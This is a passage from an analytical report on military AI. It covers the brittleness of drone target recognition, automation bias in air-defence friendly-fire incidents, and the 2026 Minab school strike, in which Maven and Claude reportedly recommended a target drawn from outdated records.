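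Fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense towns also make recognition harder, according to CSIS, which puts the average recognition range at 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. In a test that a Kyiv Independent reporter watched, light rain blurred a drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. The drone then got back on course and reached the practice target without help.

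The evidence on camouflage is contradictory. CSIS writes that AI can pick out decoys and camouflaged equipment that would fool a person, but it also lists decoys among the software's most pressing problems. A platoon commander told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that the Russians had learned to hide so well that only a person could identify them. These accounts could both be true, since software trained on one kind of camouflage may spot it better than a tired soldier would, yet fail completely on another kind. A Ukrainian weapons maker quoted by Air Force Times in 2026 recommended autonomous targeting for large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

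These hit rates are weak evidence of whether software can decide what to attack, because a pilot has already chosen the target. A hit also may not destroy the target, since a guided drone will probably strike the tank but not necessarily its weak spot. Wood and colleagues argue that the main concerns with this kind of limited autonomy are reliability and mistakes in targeting, and in Ukraine many failures simply waste a drone. A tracker that loses its truck behind trees might start following another vehicle, but it is searching a small area that a person has just looked at.

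Choosing targets is much harder. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a human, but that nobody had worked out how to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. This is partly because most of Ukraine's huge collection of war footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. According to the same article, Ukraine does not plan to let its long-range drones select their own targets any time soon, because they spend so much time over Russian cities. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026) reported that AI could help drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but still could not fully replace the operator.

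### Whether newer vision models have narrowed the gap

Developers train general-purpose vision models on far larger and more varied collections of pictures than any army has, and many of these models combine images with language. Fewer scenes should be completely new to them, so they ought to be less brittle. But there is little public evidence from weapons to confirm this.

Steckler reviewed the technical literature in August 2026 and found that the kind of detector usually fitted to drones had generally stopped improving on the leading benchmarks. The best versions small enough for a drone's computer did about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. Systems that combine vision with language-based reasoning were still largely limited to simulations and demonstrations, and they took too long to reach a decision on a drone. Benchmarks are also an imperfect measure of how well a detector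 handles unfamiliar conditions, because their test images often resemble the training images.

Drones need autonomy most when the radio link is down, and then they can't send pictures to a large model in a data centre. Developers can partly get around this by using a large model on the ground to label pictures and train a small one for the drone. Larger aircraft and boats can carry more computing power and better sensors, so any improvement may show up there first. Performance also depends on training data. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy told Steckler that crewless ships were still worse than people at spotting whales and dolphins because there is too little of it.

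General-purpose models are already in use at headquarters, where size and power matter less. Maven now includes them, but the reported benefit is faster work, not more reliable answers in unfamiliar conditions. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that in a 2025 American test of planning software, AI tools produced ten plans for a set of strikes in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The test did not involve recognising targets, but it shows that AI can produce plausible plans much faster than people can check them.

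Using one model for many tasks may also make its errors harder to notice. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general responsible for the service's battle-network programmes, favours narrow uses because operators still have a good idea of what a sensible answer looks like. Better vision would not solve every problem, since the insurgent and the armed farmer in Lewis's example may look identical even in a perfect picture.

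### Retraining on battlefield data

Many developers in Ukraine deal with brittleness by retraining their software whenever conditions change. Zvook, for example, is a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft and missiles by their sound. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then it updates all the sensors remotely. Ukrainian companies also favour small models that they can retrain quickly, and the government lets some of them use military data in a protected environment. One developer told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that he released an update every few weeks.

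This is strong evidence that retraining can fix particular failures. It doesn't remove brittleness in general, because the software has to encounter a new condition before anyone can collect examples of it. Zvook's sensors may not recognise a new drone for a week. That delay might be acceptable for an alarm network backed up by radar, but not for a weapon that attacks whatever it misidentifies.

Someone also has to notice the failure. The confidence score of the 2021 Air Force program gave no sign of trouble, so testers could find the error only by comparing the program's answers with the correct ones, which are often unavailable in combat. A drone that crashes after losing its link may send back no footage of what went wrong, and the footage that does arrive will come disproportionately from successful flights. If a strike kills a civilian and the unit records a dead fighter, retraining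 on that record will teach the software to repeat the mistake.

The US military is poorly prepared to supply such data. In 2024 the manager of an Army programme meant to provide trustworthy AI said that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy technology official said that the service captured only a tiny share of the data its warships produced. Armed forces also have much less data to start from than civilian companies. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images, which Wood and colleagues calculate would make less than ten hours of film. Waymo, the American self-driving car company, has a dataset of more than 500,000 hours. The gap is enormous, even though the comparison slightly understates the variety in the missile's training data, since well-chosen still images vary more than consecutive frames of film.

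Retraining can make something else worse, which researchers call the seesaw effect, so developers have to check for it. Steckler gives the example of autonomous vehicles that, after training on crash data, swerved so aggressively to avoid accidents that they had more of them. Thorough checks take time, because by the 3/n rule it takes 300 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. The update then has to work on every drone in service, and Ukraine has hundreds of manufacturers that use different parts.

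Militaries have to update their software faster than the enemy adapts. Suppose that collecting data, retraining, testing and distributing an update takes a total of two weeks. If the enemy changes its camouflage every eight weeks, the software is out of date a quarter of the time, rising to two thirds if the camouflage changes every three weeks. Skipping the tests would shorten the delay but risk distributing a worse program.

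Retraining also does not fix an out-of-date target list. The software may recognise a building correctly when nobody has recorded that the building's use has changed.

Ukraine has been able to collect data on the same enemy, over much the same ground, since February 2022. The US Navy has no such data for a war with China. It can photograph Chinese ships in peacetime and practise against its own decoys, but until a war starts, it cannot collect images of how Chinese forces would hide and deceive in one.

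## Do human operators catch the machine's mistakes?

When software mislabels an object, the last safeguard is often a person who must approve the attack or can stop it. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from air defence, where crews have supervised highly automated weapons since the 1980s. Some of those crews shot down friendly jets because they trusted a computer that was wrong. The crew of one ship misread data that was largely correct.

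### Why people stop checking

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because no alarm went off (an error of omission). A better system can make people more prone to these errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 research review which found that people made significantly more of them with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

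Operators miss machine errors partly because checking a reliable system rarely finds one. Suppose an air-defence computer mislabels one track in 1,000 and an operator sees 50 tracks in a shift. The operator will encounter an error about once every 20 shifts, and careful checking will seem like wasted effort on the other 19.

Watching a screen on which nothing happens is also tiring. John Hawley, who has more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot system, much of it as a US Army psychologist, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for long periods when nothing unusual is going on. In 2004 an Army general asked how to keep Patriot crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute the crew has to notice the problem, work out what is happening and act.

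Operators who mostly watch also lose skill, because they get little practice at doing the job. Marianne Bellotti (2021), in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, describes a slower version of this among intelligence analysts. Her employer, a defence software company, interviewed military staff who said senior analysts had developed their judgement through hours of dull data entry. If software takes over that work, the next generation of supervisors may not be able to recognise a correct answer.

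Better software can outweigh worse checking, but only if the improvement is large enough. The number of errors that get through is:

errors that get through = machine errors × (1 − share the operator catches)

| Invented example | Machine errors per 1,000 tracks | Share the operator catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Three times as accurate | 3.3 | 20% | 2.7 |
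| Ten times as accurate | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The second system is much better than the first but causes more accidents, because its operators have relaxed. The third is the safest, although its operators contribute nothing. An armed force could reasonably be pleased with the third system, but would be wrong to call its operators a safeguard.

### How Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using the automatic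 mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Despite the failure at Dhahran, the Army left the war very confident in the automatic mode. It then shortened operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992, but by his account the warning had no effect.

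The British Tornado lost in March 2003 was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar picked it up. The battery's computer found that the aircraft's flight matched the criteria for an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile. The criteria were generic, and the UK Ministry of Defence inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter, given what was known about Iraq's weapons. The electronic system for telling friend from foe (IFF) should have corrected the mistake, but it failed.

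A Patriot crew sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, MIT Technology Review explains, so the soldiers had little information beyond a symbol for a missile. They lacked their own communications equipment and could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the jet's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

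Commanders then tried to add a check. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004), and died instantly.

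A later CNA report, quoted by Brookings, says instead that the operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The two accounts agree that nobody checked the false track against other evidence, but they disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, human review failed partly because the officer misunderstood what his order would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

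The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) identified three main weaknesses. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as many exercises had shown it would. The links between air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The largely automatic way of operating did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also said the share of aircraft positively identified in past exercises was too low.

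The board still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. That record makes it hard to argue that the Army should have done without the automation.

The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees with much of the board's diagnosis but doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system, however good their intentions. The Army later required crews to engage aircraft in manual mode, but Brookings reports that crews still typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The computer had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false ballistic missile track. Because the Army's rule depends on how the computer classifies a target, it would not by itself have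 protected either jet. After the second shootdown, however, the Air Force also took over the authority to approve Patriot shots.

### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But sailors told the captain it was descending, and they mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

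Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted a wrong judgement. A safer reading is that the data was correct and the crew misread it, because people can only reject advice they have taken in, and these sailors may have seen what they expected to see. Confusing displays may also have contributed, as Ding's account of military software would suggest. Either way, more trust in the computer's data would have saved the airliner.

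The Gettysburg is a cruiser of the same class, with a far more modern version of Aegis. In December 2024 it was in charge of air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier group in the Red Sea. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Truman's jets attacked Houthi targets in Yemen on the night of 21 December, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected.

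Several of the ship's ways of recognising friendly aircraft were unreliable that night. Link 16, a data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, went down for about three hours in the evening. The IFF system had been failing on and off for weeks, but the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the group's airborne radar plane was having problems too.

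As the last jets came back, the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that two returning F/A-18s appeared as "unknown". The ship's team took them for anti-ship missiles and fired at both within about a minute. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

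Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information he had. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. The Navy found similar IFF software problems on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

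The crew did over-trust its equipment. The investigation mentions "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, and a crew that believes they are working will treat the lack of a friendly signal as evidence of an enemy. But the published findings do not describe the captain as following a computer's recommendation to fire, which is what the Patriot crews did.

| Shootdown | What the equipment showed | What people did | Over-trust? |
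|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A friendly jet labelled as a missile | Accepted the label | Yes |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A missile that did not exist | Readied launchers that were in automatic mode | Yes, with confusion about the mode |
| Flight 655, 1988 | Largely correct data | Misread it | No |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Friendly jets as "unknown" | Assumed that IFF and Link 16 worked | Partly |

These cases cannot show how often operators fail, because inquiries rarely follow when a crew correctly overrules a computer. Bellotti points out that American and Soviet officers dismissed false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War because they judged from experience that the computer's conclusion made no sense.

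### Experiments with aircraft identification

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by giving people advice that the researchers know is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

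After giving an answer, participants in most rounds received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience, 25 percent for those with a middling background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those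 with a perfect score.

However, it was reasonable for many participants to change their answers on the advice of a supposedly well-tested system, because on average they got only 53 percent of the practice aircraft right, barely better than chance. The top of the curve is also based on only 25 of the 9,000 participants, those who answered both of the survey's knowledge questions about AI correctly.

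In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared right and wrong advice using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
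| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. The second row adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, so the gap does not seem to come only from the cadets being better at identifying aircraft. But they differed from the public in many other ways, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that military training made the difference.

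The participants were also cadets, not serving officers, and they completed an online survey in a median of 12 minutes while under no threat of attack. The experiment did not test errors of omission, the kind that the Gettysburg's crew seems to have made.

### When people trust the machine too little

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Their figures of about 45 percent probably exaggerate this. The comparison is described as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and the paper reports 516 of these for cadets in the easier rounds. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, would have received advice in only about 524 rounds, including those in which the AI agreed with them. The 516 therefore seem to include rounds in which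 the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, cadets who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept their answer were counted as rejecting good advice.

Trusting the machine too little is also dangerous. Hawley points out that if many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on controlling each interception will be overwhelmed. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There was often too little time to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. The order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

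Human intervention can sometimes make a system less safe. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots during a catapult launch from a carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can, and a correction by hand makes a crash more likely. This works because the task is narrow and the Navy has repeated it for decades, whereas identifying an aircraft in a crowded war zone is much less predictable.

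A rule that tells operators to be more sceptical would prevent some mistaken shootdowns but let some missiles through. Houthi forces had tried to attack American ships more than 200 times before the Gettysburg fired on the two jets. If its crew had hesitated over a real missile, many more than two people could have been in danger.

### Do the remedies work?

Training looks promising in the West Point results but less so in the Army's own experience. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and showed them how to question its labels. But it did not lengthen the training much, and kept moving people to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still happened in tests when events departed from the script. The old training consisted largely of rote drills and produced operators as brittle as the software, so he wants crews to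 practise on hard cases.

A very short course might even make things worse. In the nine-country survey, people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none. The survey compared different people at one moment, so it does not prove that a short course would have this effect. But the result is a good reason to test operators after training rather than assume it worked.

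Displaying the machine's uncertainty can help only if the display is accurate. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, so they paid attention to such information. But the researchers had randomised the advice, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The Air Force program that reported 90 percent confidence but was right only 25 percent of the time would also have misled operators who took its confidence score seriously. Explanations can backfire too. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

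A plain warning that a sensor has failed may be more useful than a percentage. The Gettysburg's watch team needed to know that IFF was not working more than it needed a precise probability that each jet was hostile.

The same research favours designs that make users think critically and verify the machine's output independently, for example by making them commit to a judgement before they see its recommendation. Both aircraft experiments did this, which may partly explain why so few people followed wrong advice. But neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so their results don't show how much the step helped. Operators also need evidence of their own to judge. Participants could look at the aircraft itself, whereas the operators who fired on the Tornado had only an icon that the computer had already labelled.

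Bellotti describes another approach, used by Google, which deliberately causes faults in some of its very reliable services because engineers had begun to design other systems as if those services could never fail. An air-defence unit could do something similar in exercises by inserting false tracks and switching off IFF without warning. Crews would then practise noticing failures that they might otherwise first meet in combat, though there is no comparable evidence yet that this reduces shootdowns.

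### What a real check requires

American air and missile defences have long had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley says that nobody has ever clearly defined the term, and that officials sometimes accept "a warm body" at the controls as enough. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Kahn likewise warns that having a person in the loop can create a false sense of security.

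The shootdowns suggest what an operator needs in order to catch a mistake:

- **Independent evidence.** If everything on the screen comes from the software that made the recommendation, the operator can only agree or guess. A second sensor or a call to another unit gives the operator something to compare.
- **Time to use it.** One minute was too short for the Tornado's attackers to get help from a headquarters that they could barely reach.
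- **Knowledge of the system's state.** The officer in the second Patriot shootdown apparently overlooked the automatic mode, and the Gettysburg's team did not know that IFF was down.
- **Practice with difficult cases.** An operator who has seen only correct recommendations has never had to recognise a wrong one.
- **A workable way to refuse.** In automatic mode, an operator who hesitates has in effect approved the shot. Crews also need to know that they will not be punished for a reasonable refusal.

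An armed force can test whether its operators provide a real check by planting errors in realistic exercises and counting how many they catch. It would also have to count the correct recommendations they reject, since an operator who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Under the 3/n rule described earlier, an operator who catches all 30 planted errors could still miss as many as one in ten.

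Operators cannot check for the machine's mistakes when missiles arrive faster than anyone can assess them. Hawley accepts automatic fire in those conditions, so the important human decision comes before the attack. A commander has to decide whether to switch on the automatic mode, and must either keep friendly aircraft out of the area or make sure the battery can recognise them.

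## The Minab school strike and the speed of AI-assisted targeting

An air-defence crew may have one minute to decide whether to fire, but planners who select fixed targets, such as bases and depots, can check them weeks or months before a war. Yet on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing at least 157 people, most of them children. The American target list included the school as a military site, and the Pentagon's main targeting software had reportedly recommended it. Accounts of the military's investigation differ on how much the software contributed to the mistake.

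### From data to an approved strike

Palantir's Maven Smart System gathers surveillance, sensor readings, intelligence and logistics data on one screen. It suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance while American forces planned the campaign, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Albergotti (2026) adds in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can help staff decide how to hit a target, including which munitions to use and how much fuel the mission needs. AI tools also help to assess the results of a strike.

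The American version runs partly on Claude, a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to read and write documents) from the AI company Anthropic. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises relevant material. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a larger role, in which Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These descriptions may refer to different steps. For example, a summary of several reports could lead an officer to a site, which Maven could then put on a ranked list.

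Fixed sites usually reach the list through an older process. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy locations, each with an identification number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, use these entries to develop targets. Someone nominates a site, lawyers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's head, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

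Whoever makes that decision relies on the file they are given. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a lawyer who relied on the DIA's old classification of the Minab site would not have found the mistake.

### How much time there was for each target

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that CENTCOM used Maven and Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, slightly slower than O'Connor's "about a month" implied. Strike counts can be higher than target counts. By 11 March, for example, Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, while American forces had hit 5,500 targets, about 460 a day.

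A simple calculation shows what such numbers mean for the people who check targets. A day has 1,440 minutes, so if review teams work around the clock:

minutes per target = number of teams × 1,440 ÷ targets per day

| Targets per day | One team | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| 340 (roughly the campaign's average number of strikes) | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 (the first day) | 1.4 minutes | 14 minutes |
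| 5,000 (the highest daily figure that Kane and Chaudhry cite for Maven) | 17 seconds | 2.9 minutes |

The targeting was less rushed than the first-day figures suggest, because planners had prepared many of the targets earlier. The United States had spent decades developing plans and targets for a war with Iran, and the Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before this war. If planners had fully checked 900 of the 1,000 targets in advance, ten teams would have had almost two and a half hours for each of the other 100.

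But early preparation saves time only if the file is still correct. If a team needs two hours to compare an old file with recent images and public information, ten teams working around the clock could recheck 1,000 targets in a little over eight days. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so in principle they could have made time for this.

### How a school stayed on the target list

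The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence was built between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The school also had an online presence for years, and Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings revealed it.

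In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says the tool was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and government auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

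An American official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* names no sources for this part of the story, and most of what is public about the American side comes from anonymous officials.

The military had several later chances to catch the error. When the DIA's information is old, officers are supposed to check it against satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. By March, investigators had not established why nobody did so. An optional procedure called target vetting also checks the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a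 campaign would be unthinkable.

The most damaging claim is that commanders knew the data was old. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that the databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Cohen's sources say senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they hurried to supply targets for the start of the war.

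Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site either, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's centre for such work shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025.

### The strike and the death toll

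Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at around 10:45. One father, whose sons aged seven and eight were both killed, told the Washington Post that he was waiting outside for them when the first explosion threw him backwards.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school, whereas Just Security's article describes three. The article says that the principal had moved pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion and that the second missile hit that room. The UN mission also found that the building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If so, the missiles hit the target their operators had chosen, and the mistake was in choosing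 it.

Airwars (2026), a London-based group that records civilian casualties, estimates that at least 157 people died and 95 were injured, with an upper estimate of 168 deaths. It has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials initially reported at least 175 deaths, and state media later settled on 168. Cohen attributes a figure of 168 children and 14 adults to state media, perhaps because the total was confused with the number of children. Airwars' count is the most reliable minimum because it is based on individually identified victims.

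### What the investigations have found

On 11 March The New York Times reported the military's preliminary findings that the United States was responsible and that CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data that still listed the school as a military target. Investigators had considered whether AI had caused the mistake. Officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and described it as a common human error in wartime.

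A week later, Albergotti's sources also blamed people. They said the base would have been a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. But another person familiar with the planning said staff had added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and it was unclear whether the school was one of them.

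Bloomberg's investigation gave AI a larger role. Its sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, agreed that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They said that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

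These accounts are partly compatible, since one person could have failed to update the entry and others could then have trusted a recommendation based on it. They disagree about whether Maven made the old error harder to catch. Bloomberg's later account deserves somewhat more weight because its sources took part in the review, while the officials who spoke in March knew only the preliminary findings. Both groups may also have had reasons to slant their accounts. Officials who support Maven may want to protect it, and officers who approved the target may want some of the blame to fall on the system.

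The full report could settle much of this, but the Pentagon had not published it by 23 October. An officer from outside CENTCOM reportedly submitted a first version in April. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted Cooper as saying the inquiry was "coming to an end". By early July the Pentagon had still not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. One official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage, but another source said that both could have gone ahead together. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections.

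President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, and in the summer he said he did not think the United States had carried it out. In March, Democratic members of Congress had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Maven identified the school as a target and whether a person checked the target, according to Common Dreams. The Pentagon gave no public answer.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but the US government rejected the mission's report. Just Security's article argues that the military broke its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, but that a mistake based on old records lacks the intent a war crime requires. A commander who consciously disregarded clear information might still be responsible. The warnings CNN described are relevant here, but they were about the age of the data, and nobody has reported that they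 mentioned a school.

### What AI contributed

The claim that AI chose the wrong target through its own error has the least support. No published account describes such an error, such as image-recognition software mistaking the school for a naval building or Claude inventing a military use for it. Maven does make recognition errors. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that it identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, and less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. But the records already listed the school as a military site, so a recognition error is not needed to explain the strike.

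There is better evidence that AI passed on a human error. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven put a site with an outdated label on a list of recommended targets. Just Security's article suggests that such software can give an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who sees a ranked target with exact coordinates may assume that someone has checked it recently. This is a form of automation bias, but unlike in the Patriot cases, the officers had far more than a minute and could have looked at other evidence.

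Maven may have made it easier to trust the entry for Minab, but the same kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly concluded that the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens.

The third claim is that speed removed the chance to catch the mistake. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because the operation was so large and fast. Another said that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA's analysts at CENTCOM. The strongest evidence comes from Cohen's sources, who say that commanders ignored the warnings to save time and that this directly contributed to the strike.

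But speed cannot explain why nobody corrected the entry between 2019 and 2026. And if commanders saw warnings and decided to go ahead, they had a chance to stop the strike. The military seems to have missed its last opportunities to find an old error because it acted in haste.

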